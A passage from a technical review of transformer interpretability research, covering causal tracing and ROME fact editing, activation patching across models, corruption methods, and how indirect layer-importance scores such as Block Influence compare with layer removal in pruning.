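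A further test supports a special role for the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a residual vector at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of it. Keeping the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not cause this loss. They propose that the middle MLPs look up properties of the subject and that attention later copies these properties to the prompt's last token.

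Individual prompts often depart from the average. In the prompt about the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring one vector at the subject's last token raised the probability of the correct answer to 19.5%. This recovered 60% of the lost probability, compared with 47% when they used the same layer for every prompt. The early site is therefore at different layers for different facts.

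### Where to edit a fact

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change what the model believes. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME, which treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a store of keys and values. It replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat{W}$ such that

$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where the key $k_*$ stands for "Space Needle" and the value $v_*$ makes the model answer "Paris", while other keys keep their values as nearly as possible. The edits carried over best to rephrased prompts at about layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation.

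The agreement holds between two averages but disappears for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J. They patched the MLP outputs of five layers at a time and kept the token with the strongest effect at each layer. Because these are MLP outputs, the ends of the profile are not guaranteed. Many facts peaked outside the range of layers that ROME and its successor edit. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where that fact has a strong trace.

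Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At the sixth layer, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation is presumably between the last layer and the others, which leaves tracing little to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and goals, and with other measures of success, such as whether an edit carries over to paraphrases. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing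 never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a noised prompt, the same input that tracing uses.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one of them can override what the others contribute. They find this puzzling because they assume that a transformer's layers can't be reordered without great damage. The experiments on Llama2-7B make this less puzzling, since the model's middle layers share a representation and tolerate some reordering. Tracing can still correctly identify where a running model carries a fact, but that isn't necessarily the best place to edit it.

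Some later editing work still chooses layers by tracing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) edits the first MLP of a two-layer toy model because tracing gives it the higher score. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traces the words that state the relation, such as "is in", and chooses the fifth MLP layer. Neither choice directly conflicts with the findings on GPT-J, because both papers use one layer for all edits instead of relying on each fact's own trace. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also starts by locating the states that matter for recall, but it then tests directly where editing works by comparing ROME edits at different layers of Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b.

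### A question from one prompt, a story from another

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied tasks in which the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to find it. They wrote 15 sets of these tasks, called ORION, in six areas including question answering, translation and code. Each patching experiment used two prompts that differed in both the text and the question, and they patched the residual stream only at the last token.

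Suppose the prompt that receives the patch tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The vector comes from a prompt with a story set in Valencia, which asks for the city. For question answering in Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the result depended on the layer of the patch:

| Layer of the patch | Answer in this example | What the model has combined |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Its own story and its own question |
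| 15 or 16 | Paris | Its own story and the other question |
| After 27 | Valencia | The other story and the other question |

The results in the first and last rows must occur at some depth. A patch at the embedding changes nothing because both prompts end in the same words, and a patch after the last layer replaces the answer. The setup doesn't guarantee the result in the middle row, where the model gives an answer that is right for neither prompt. At that depth, the last token's vector seems to encode the question in a form that works with any story, and later layers then retrieve the answer. The patch worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector encodes more than the wording.

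Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families. They kept the 106 model-task pairs in which the unaltered model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, the patched model gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the unaltered model normally gives a right answer. In Llama 2 70B, the effect was strongest between layers 39 and 43 of 80 for every task, about the same relative depth as in Pythia-2.8b. In most other models, the effect came earlier for simple pattern-copying tasks than for the rest.

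In this sense, middle layers process the request and late layers retrieve the answer, but only at the last token. In Pythia-2.8b, the success of the patch jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, which is too sudden for the model to have worked out the question there. Variengien and Winsor think that earlier layers do much of this work at the question's tokens and that attention then passes the result to the last token. The pattern is also less regular within layers, where some of Pythia-2.8b's attention heads helped to write the answer only for particular cities, such as Cusco.

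### How long an earlier answer stays put

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) follows the changed token, which corresponds to the country's row in the invented table, rather than the last token, as ORION does. Armstrong tested how a model's answer to one yes/no question, such as "Is chess a sport?", shifts its answer to another about the same thing, such as "Is chess a game?". He fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No", so that the two conversations differed in only one token, and measured the difference in the log-odds of answering "Yes" to the second question. He then copied the residual vector of the first answer from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation at different depths.

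The share must be 1 at the embedding, and the measured value was within about 0.01 of that in all 22 models. The depth at which the share falls shows where information about the earlier answer has already reached later tokens. In the Qwen models, the share stayed near 1 until 35–65% of the way through the network and then fell steeply. In the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral models, it began to fall at 15–30% and declined gradually. On identical questions, the same information thus moves through a narrow band of layers in the Qwen models and a wide band in the others.

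Two of the models have unusual profiles. In the base version of Qwen3-4B, the share rose as high as 1.35 partway through the network, so a patch there shifted the second answer more than actually changing the first answer did. In Llama-3.1-70B, a share of about 0.18 remained in the final layers. This is possible because the share is guaranteed to be zero only after the last layer, and attention in the final layers can still read the earlier answer directly.

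The profile also gives little information about which components do the reading. Armstrong found that ten attention heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest instruction-tuned models but only 28–40% of it in models with 70 billion parameters or more. In one version of Qwen3-4B, changing only the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) reversed the direction in which the heads pushed the second answer.

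### Two peaks in a Mamba model

An experimenter can also patch the residual stream without predetermining the effect at the first and last layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, did this in Mamba-370m, a 48-layer model that carries information between tokens in a running state instead of through attention. Each prompt introduced three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and ended as two of them, Lauren and Isaac, were giving a necklace to someone. The correct continuation was the third name, "Lucas". They inserted vectors from a corrupted prompt into the clean run, rather than the reverse. They changed only the copy of the stream that a single layer reads, so later layers still received the original stream plus whatever that layer now added. Corrupting the input of layer 0 this way leaves the clean embedding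 in the stream, so the effect need not be large.

The effect was nevertheless largest at layers 0 and 39, as it was when each layer's output was set to zero. The profile has isolated spikes rather than a U shape, because eight more layers follow layer 39.

The two layers have different functions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso searched for small sets of layers that must move information between tokens for the model to solve the task. Layers 39 and 15 were in every such set, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Layer 0 therefore mostly processes each token separately, which fits its position directly after the embedding. These results come from one small model and one kind of sentence, in which every name is a single token.

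### What moves the peaks

The peaks in GPT-2 XL depend a good deal on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the fact-tracing experiment on 145 pairs of prompts with two kinds of corruption, adding noise to the subject and replacing it with a similar one. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLP profile around layer 16, but with replacement the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they patched together.

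Both kinds of corruption remove the subject, but noise also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Nanda have some evidence that this disturbs other parts of the model. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads copy a name into the answer, and on clean prompts they put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a replacement they attend just as strongly to the other name, but after noise they split their attention between the two, 26% and 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered the whole answer after a replacement but only about half of it after noise.

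They therefore recommend replacement where suitable pairs exist. They don't claim that the results from noise are illusory, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues had found similar traces with several forms of noise, though noise one third as strong damaged the answer too little to show any clear pattern. Their checks did not include replacing the subject.

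The choice of output measure changes which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers of GPT-2 XL and divided the total for the last token of the subject by the total for its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the prompt is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference, the middle tokens of the subject matter more than the last one, so part of the evidence for a special role of the last token comes from measuring probability instead. Measuring probability also makes it harder to detect components that work against the right answer. If corruption has reduced the right answer's probability to 3%, restoring such a component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, however strongly the component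 affects the logits.

Patching a window of several layers at once makes peaks taller. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of jointly restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLP outputs with the sum of their separate effects. The joint peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peaks, respectively, while patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. A window can detect layers that work together, but the result measures the whole window's effect, not that of the layer at its centre.

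The results also depend on which words the experimenter changes. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the experimenter can replace the second "John" or change both names where they first appear. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three main heads that copy the name, while changing the names at their first mention revealed all three with almost every technique. Replacing the second "John" changes which name is repeated, whereas the other method changes the names themselves, so the two trace different information.

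These studies tend to set aside another peak. Zhang and Nanda report large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL and attribute them to the MLP of layer 0, which strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. With that peak included, their MLP profile under noise is high at the start and again in the middle, but not at the end.

### Newer models and other tasks

Poonia and Jain (2025) used replacement on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. They told the model to answer MMLU questions as, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student", so that the prompts differed in one token. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as the first persona but not as the second. The MLP outputs of the first three layers and the attention outputs of the ninth to eleventh layers had the largest effects.

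The early MLP peak is an indirect effect. Poonia and Jain also measured each MLP's direct effect by changing its contribution to the final vector without letting later layers respond. By that measure, only MLPs near the end had any effect. The shape of the MLP profile therefore depends on whether later layers can respond, even with the same model and prompts. Results differed somewhat in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the 18th MLP and the first attention sublayer also had large effects. The size of the effects also depended on the pair of personas. Swapping "good" for "sharp", which means nearly the same, had noticeably less effect in every model.

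*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison between models, with tests on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of its methods uses a task vector. The experimenter shows the model five examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and copies the last token's residual vector at one layer into a prompt that has a new word and no examples. If the model then gives the opposite of the new word, the vector has transferred the task.

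If both prompts end in the same token, this method's profile must instead be highest in the middle in any model where it works. A patch at the embedding changes nothing, and a patch after the last layer gives the answer for the old word, so the method can succeed only in between. Patching the residual stream can therefore give a U or an upside-down U, depending entirely on what the experimenter counts as success.

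Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer on 11 tasks and found that success varied widely between models. Task vectors worked in GPT-J, as earlier research reported, but were unreliable in Pythia 6.9B and Qwen-2.5 7B. Results also varied widely for a second method, which inserts the summed outputs of selected attention heads, and many models gained nothing from this kind of steering. Variengien and Winsor's results were far more uniform, but they tested each model only on tasks it could already do well, and the models only had to find an answer in the prompt.

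## Indirect importance scores and whether they agree with removal

Removal and patching both require a separate run of the altered model for every layer. Engineers who want to prune a model often estimate the effect of removal with a score calculated from the intact model, which takes less compute. Many published importance profiles plot a score of this kind, so they are evidence about the U-shaped profile only to the extent that the score agrees with removal.

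### Four substitutes for removal

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced Block Influence, which measures how far a layer turns the residual stream. If $h_l$ is a token's vector when it enters layer $l$, then

$$\text{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens of a sample text. Here is how it works for a stream with only two components:

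| Layer | Input | What the layer adds | Output | Cosine | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | (12, 0) | (0, 3) | (12, 3) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| C | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |

Layers A and B add the same vector, but B gets about a seventh of A's score because its input is longer. The stream tends to grow with depth in pre-norm models, so Block Influence can fall with depth even if the layers' outputs don't shrink. Layer C doubles the stream's length and scores zero, but it still affects the result. If the next layer adds (0, 3), the stream ends at (8, 3) with layer C and (4, 3) without it, and these vectors point in different directions.

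Taylor scores use gradients. They estimate how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if each weight $w$ in the layer became zero, and add up the sizes of these changes:

$$T_l = \sum_{w \in l} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\, w \right|$$

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, while removing a layer sets all its weights to zero at once. The absolute values also keep positive and negative effects from cancelling. If removing one weight would raise the loss by 0.2 and removing another would lower it by 0.2, the pair contributes 0.4 to the score.

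Weight magnitude is simpler still. It is the sum of $|w|$ over the layer, and calculating it requires no text. The last substitute is the size of the fine-tuning update, $\lVert \Delta W_l \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the layer's weights. It measures how much each layer changes when the model learns a new task, but the layers that change most need not be the ones whose removal would hurt performance most.

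A high value means an important layer in some papers and a redundant one in others. Men and colleagues subtract the cosine from one, so a high Block Influence means an important layer. *Prune & Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for the cosine itself, so a high value means a redundant layer. Layer B would score 0.03 by the first definition and 0.97 by the second. A U-shaped profile in one paper can therefore correspond to an upside-down U in another.

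### What profiles the scores give

Men and colleagues compared Block Influence with single-layer removal in Llama2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, a model trained mainly on Chinese text. The two measures were positively correlated. Removal did the most damage at the first layers and the last one, and the most dispensable layers were in the middle and later parts of the network. The importance of the last layer was a surprise, because Men and colleagues expected depth to make pre-norm layers more redundant. They therefore removed its two sublayers separately from Llama2-7B and measured perplexity on 100 samples from books:

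| Part of the last layer removed | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.60 | 0 |
| Attention | 7.65 | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward | 12.35 | 0.49 |
| Both | 13.37 | 0.56 |

They suggest that the last feed-forward sublayer works as part of the classifier that chooses the next token. The table shows that the damage comes almost entirely from this sublayer, but it doesn't test the explanation.

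Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, found runs of neighbouring layers with high cosine similarity in Llama2-7B and three OPT models. They prefer cosine similarity to perplexity after removal because it selects the same layers whatever sample text they use. But a score can be stable because it doesn't measure how much a layer matters for a particular task. When Men and colleagues cut about 27% of Llama2-7B's parameters by deleting the layers with the lowest Block Influence, MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, while the score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

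*Prune & Comp* compares several scores by the perplexity of the pruned model, averaged over three collections of text:

| How the layers were chosen | Llama-2-7B, 9 of 32 removed | Llama-3-8B, 5 of 32 removed |
|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Perplexity after removal | 33.2 | 15.5 |
| Block Influence | 56.1 | 28.7 |
| Taylor, end layers protected | 56.1 | 512.8 |
| Magnitude, end layers protected | 228.0 | 44.5 |

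In Llama-2-7B, Block Influence and the Taylor score led to identical perplexities on all three collections, so they almost certainly selected the same nine layers. In Llama-3-8B, the Taylor score's selection led to a perplexity about 18 times as high as Block Influence's. Two indirect scores that agree in one model therefore may not agree in another. The direct test did best in both models, but it had an advantage because it selected layers using the same kind of measure used to evaluate the result.

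Some of the damage comes from changes in the stream's length, which the cosine doesn't measure. Every layer in these two models increased the average size of the stream's components, and one early layer increased it by more than 70%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compensated by scaling up the stream after each removal, then used the repaired model to choose the next layer. This lowered perplexity in Llama-3-8B from 28.7 to 14.6 for Block Influence and from 512.8 to 16.3 for the Taylor score. The repaired runs may have removed different layers, so the scaling may not explain the whole improvement.

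### The rule that protects both ends

The Taylor and magnitude methods in that comparison never remove the first four or the last two layers, whatever their scores. *Prune & Comp* attributes this rule to *Shortened LLaMA*, a 2024 paper on layer pruning, and explains that removing these layers causes severe drops in performance.

Removal experiments strongly support protecting layer 0 and, in many models, give some support for protecting the last layer. They give much weaker support for the exact number of layers to protect. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found only the first layer crucial, and in Llama2-7B, Men and colleagues singled out only one layer at the output end. A fixed number also protects a different share of each model, since six layers are 19% of a 32-layer model but 7.5% of an 80-layer one.

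The rule also produces a U shape in any later count of which layers survive pruning. Suppose an engineer protects six of 32 layers, all at the two ends, and deletes seven of the other 26 at random. Over many repetitions, the protected layers always survive and each of the others survives about 73% of the time. A plot of survival against depth is high at both ends, even though the deletions were random. Good results from such a method can't confirm that the end layers matter, because the method never removes them.

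### A small turn with a large effect

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) tests Block Influence against the accuracy a model loses when a given layer is removed. It scores each layer by dividing that loss by the intact model's accuracy above chance, with a maximum score of 1. The score is negative if the model does better without the layer.

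Hinostroza and colleagues tested three older 32-layer models on ten datasets. The correlation between Block Influence and the loss of accuracy had a strength of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Squaring these figures shows that Block Influence accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. They left out the first two and last two layers because these were obviously relevant and behaved as outliers. Block Influence is therefore a poor guide to the order of the middle 28 layers, but it may still distinguish the ends from the middle.

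They also report that Block Influence gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. The errors are less severe than this figure suggests, because a rank that is off by one place counts as wrong. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. By their more lenient count, 53.6% of cases were substantial errors.

Block Influence fails most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo, which scores low even though removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average. Layer 8 was also critical, so OLMo's accuracy profile has isolated spikes that do not appear in its cosine profile.

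Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the failure can be as bad as one likes. For any dataset with distinct inputs, they construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong without its lowest-scoring layer, however close to zero that score is. A simplified version of their proof has three layers and a stream with three components, one for answer A, one for answer B and one that has no effect on the answer:

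| Stage | A | B | Unused | Block Influence of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| After layer 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.005 |
| After layer 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

Layer 2 adds ten times the value of A to A and clears the unused component, so the model answers A. Without layer 1, A stays at zero, layer 2 has nothing to amplify, and the model answers B. Layer 1 scores low because the large unused component hides its small addition, and layers 0 and 2 score high mostly for changing that component. The proof shows that Block Influence can fail this way, and the correlations show that it does badly in trained models too.

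The change in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed, because gains and losses cancel. Chen, Hu and colleagues compared the answers of Llama2-7B before and after pruning on 3,498 reading-comprehension questions. Pruning turned 305 right answers wrong and 353 wrong answers right. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.9%, so the score for the removed layers would be slightly negative, even though 19% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. They suspect that many of the new correct answers were guesses.

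### How the ranking shifts during pruning

The accuracy-based ranking depends on which other layers are present. Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers from Mistral-7B one at a time, taking the lowest-scoring layer and retesting the rest after each removal. On MathInstruct, a collection of maths problems, layer 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after some later layers were removed. Layer 31 became less important once layer 23 was removed. They speculate that layer 31 had been correcting harm done by layer 23, whose removal had raised accuracy by about 25%. These accuracies cover only the last token of each example, so they don't show how many problems the model solved.

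Deleting the eight layers that scored lowest in the intact model left an accuracy of 0.22. Retesting the remaining layers after each removal led to a different eight and an accuracy of 0.44. Block Influence depends much less on which other layers are present. A layer's input and output don't depend on the layers after it, so removing a layer can change the Block Influence only of later layers.

Accuracy-based pruning also gave better models. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers, the model averaged 67.5% on eight benchmarks if they chose the layers by accuracy and 59.5% if they chose them by Block Influence. The intact model averaged 70.0%. But the accuracy score used labelled questions from each benchmark's training set. When they chose layers by accuracy on C4, a collection of web text, the average was 50.2%. Pruning a quarter of the model by accuracy also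 took 4.6 hours on average, compared with about nine minutes for Block Influence.

When a quarter of the layers are removed, retraining eliminates most of the advantage of using accuracy to choose them. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers, the retrained models scored 60.5 when layers were chosen by accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by Block Influence. Random removal was also competitive. The choice mattered more when half the layers were removed, with scores of 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for Block Influence and 20.5 for random removal.

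### Linear blocks that are costly to replace

A different kind of indirect score measures how simple a layer's computation is. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, replaced single feed-forward sublayers with the best linear map from their inputs to outputs. The linear share, $R^2$, is the fraction of the sublayer's output variance that this map reproduces on text not used to fit it. The three models compared are small, with 12 layers each.

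| Model | Layer 1: linear share | Layer 1: rise in perplexity | Layer 10: linear share | Layer 10: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.45 | 63 | 0.86 | 12 |
| Llama-160m | 0.47 | 19 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

Layer 10 of Pythia is considerably more linear than layer 10 of GPT-2, yet replacing it raises perplexity by more than twice as many points. Part of this difference may come from the models' different baselines, because the same rise in loss adds more points when perplexity is already higher. Another possible reason is that $R^2$ gives most weight to the components that vary most, so the 14% of variance that the linear map misses in Pythia may contain information that is important for prediction. Block Influence has a similar weakness, because a small change to the vector can have a large effect on the output.

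A high linear share also does not mean that a layer is dispensable, because a linear operation can be essential. Whipp replaces the sublayer with a fitted map, whereas removal puts nothing in its place. In GPT-2, the linear share peaks at 0.996 in layer 2, falls to 0.22 in layer 8 and recovers to 0.71 in the last layer. The least linear sublayers are therefore towards the middle, where Lad and colleagues found that removing whole layers did relatively little damage.

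### Where a model depends on its layers and where it changes

The inverse relationship that Abbes and colleagues found between removal damage and the size of fine-tuning updates doesn't hold in every model. They call the damage from skipping a layer its necessity, and the size of its fine-tuning update its plasticity. They mainly measure plasticity with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For each of ten tasks, they ranked the layers by both measures and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

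The table gives the average correlation across the tasks, followed by two controls. One leaves layer 0 out of both rankings, and the other replaces LoRA with fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Model | Layers | Correlation | Without layer 0 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
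| Qwen3-8B | 36 | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | +0.10 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | Not tested |
| Mamba-130m | 24 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Mamba-370m | 48 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
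| Mamba-790m | 48 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | +0.28 | +0.29 | Not tested |

The correlation is negative in all eight transformers up to 14 billion parameters and positive in all four Mamba models. Qwen3-0.6B's correlation of −0.25 could be chance, because two unrelated rankings of 28 layers would typically have a correlation about 0.19 away from zero on one task. The consistent sign within each group is better evidence than any single value, though models from one family aren't fully independent.

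The boundary at 14 billion parameters is also less sharp than it seems. With LoRA, Qwen3-14B is as close to zero as Qwen3-32B, although full fine-tuning gives it a clearer negative value. Full fine-tuning preserved the sign in all 13 models that Abbes and colleagues retrained, two of which are not in the table. They didn't retrain the 32B and 70B models, so the near-zero results at that scale come only from LoRA.

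Another control restricts both measures to the same kind of sublayer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between them stayed negative for both attention (−0.58) and feed-forward sublayers (−0.27). In Qwen3-8B, it was −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for feed-forward sublayers, so the negative correlation in that model is not robust.

The two largest transformers may show near-zero agreement for different reasons. In Qwen3-32B, the layers that typically changed most were 4–6 and 60–63, so plasticity is high near both ends. Qwen3-14B has a similar pattern. In Llama-3.1-70B, plasticity is mostly concentrated in layers 64–79, but the most necessary layers apart from layer 0 include 13–19, 35 and 73, which are spread over much of the network.

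Three further models lie outside the two main groups. RWKV6-3B, another recurrent model, has a correlation of 0.54. Falcon-Mamba-7B has a correlation of −0.02, so the correlation is not positive for every Mamba-style model. Zamba2-2.7B, which combines 45 Mamba layers with nine that include attention, has a correlation of 0.05. Those nine are 16.7% of its layers but account for 36.3% of the LoRA updates and only 10.4% of the necessity. Even within one model, the layers that change most in fine-tuning need not be the ones whose removal does the most damage.

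Abbes and colleagues also compared other indirect scores with removal. In transformers, a layer's gradient size correlated with necessity at 0.47 and with plasticity at −0.66, and its activation size correlated with necessity at −0.35 and with plasticity at 0.84. Gradient size is therefore a moderate guide to the effect of removal, but activation size tends to rank layers in the wrong order.

### How two one-sided profiles make a U

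In Qwen3-8B, necessity is concentrated at layer 0, and the layers that change most in fine-tuning are mostly 28–35. Neither profile is a U, but combining them would produce one. The table shows this with invented shares for a six-layer model:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of necessity | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of plasticity | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
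| Average of the two | 32.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 10% | 17.5% | 22.5% |

The high value at the end of the last row shows only that fine-tuning changes the last layers a lot, which doesn't mean that the pretrained model depends on them. Anyone who supports a U-shaped profile by citing removal studies for the early layers and fine-tuning studies for the late ones is also treating change under fine-tuning as evidence of dependence.

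Abbes and colleagues' removal results show some sign that the output end of transformers is important. The last layer is among the six most necessary in their summary for Llama-3.1-8B, and among the top eight on three of ten tasks in Qwen3-32B. But layer 0 still accounts for most of the summed damage, 54% in the Llama model and 60% in the Qwen model.

Mamba-790m, which is not a transformer, has the removal profile that most clearly shows high importance at both ends. Layers 0, 1 and 47 were among its five most necessary on all ten tasks, and layer 46 was on nine. Layer 0 accounts for only 9% of the summed damage, so it doesn't dominate as it does in transformers. The profile isn't a smooth U, though, because layer 34 is also in the top five on most tasks. In Mamba-370m, the top five are typically layers 0, 39, 45, 46 and 47. Layers 0 and 39 were also the two that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso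 found most important when they patched the same model.

In Mamba-790m, the layers that typically change most in fine-tuning are 2, 20, 38, 40 and 41, and none of these is among the five most necessary on any task. The positive correlation between change and necessity must therefore come from layers lower in the rankings.

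## What early, middle and late layers are observed to do

A score for how much a layer matters leaves open what the layer does. Lad and colleagues propose that the U-shaped profile they found reflects a division of labour, in which a transformer works through four stages in order:

| Stage | Where | What the layers do | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
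| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features of meaning | Word senses are easiest to detect; provisional predictions stay uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Predictions narrow; neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Final layers | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens appear; repeating layers raises confidence |

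They took these measurements on up to 16 models, adding Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models to the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models of their removal tests. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters.

### Joining tokens into words

A tokenizer often splits a long word such as "refurbishments" into several tokens, and a model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. Lad and colleagues measured the share of attention that each layer gives to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Early layers attend strongly to nearby tokens, and this tendency weakens with depth. Csordás and colleagues point out that the weakening could mean either that later layers attend to more distant tokens or that they spread their attention over more tokens. Attention to a nearby token also doesn't show that the layer is combining it with another token.

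Lad and colleagues tested single attention heads by comparing 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 made the last token of the word attend most strongly to the word's first token, and this pattern was absent from the other sequences. A head that combines tokens into words would behave this way, but they don't report switching it off to see whether the model then misreads long words.

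They make a stronger claim about layer 0, which they treat as an extension of the embedding and describe as "*only* a function of the current token". Taken literally, this is wrong, because layer 0 contains attention. Its attention output at token $t$ has the form

$$a_0[t] = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s$$

for each head, where $v_s$ comes from the embedding of token $s$ and $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to it. The output depends on earlier tokens unless all the attention goes to token $t$ itself.

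Layer 0 acts as a second embedding table to the extent that its output depends only on the current token. In Pythia, this is true of the layer's MLP, which sees only the current token's embedding because attention and the MLP run in parallel. In GPT-2, the MLP also receives the attention output. The description could still be a good approximation for the whole layer if the attention output has little influence at this depth. One could check by running layer 0 on each token in isolation, passing the result to the rest of the model, and seeing whether the predictions stay about the same.

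### Features before predictions

Lad and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors, to find out which layers represent word meaning. Each probe received a word's vectors from two sentences, such as "bank" in one about a river and one about a robbery, and had to decide whether the word had the same sense in both. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. A linear probe therefore detects word senses best at mid-depth, but a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

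For the predictions themselves they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an earlier depth:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U)$$

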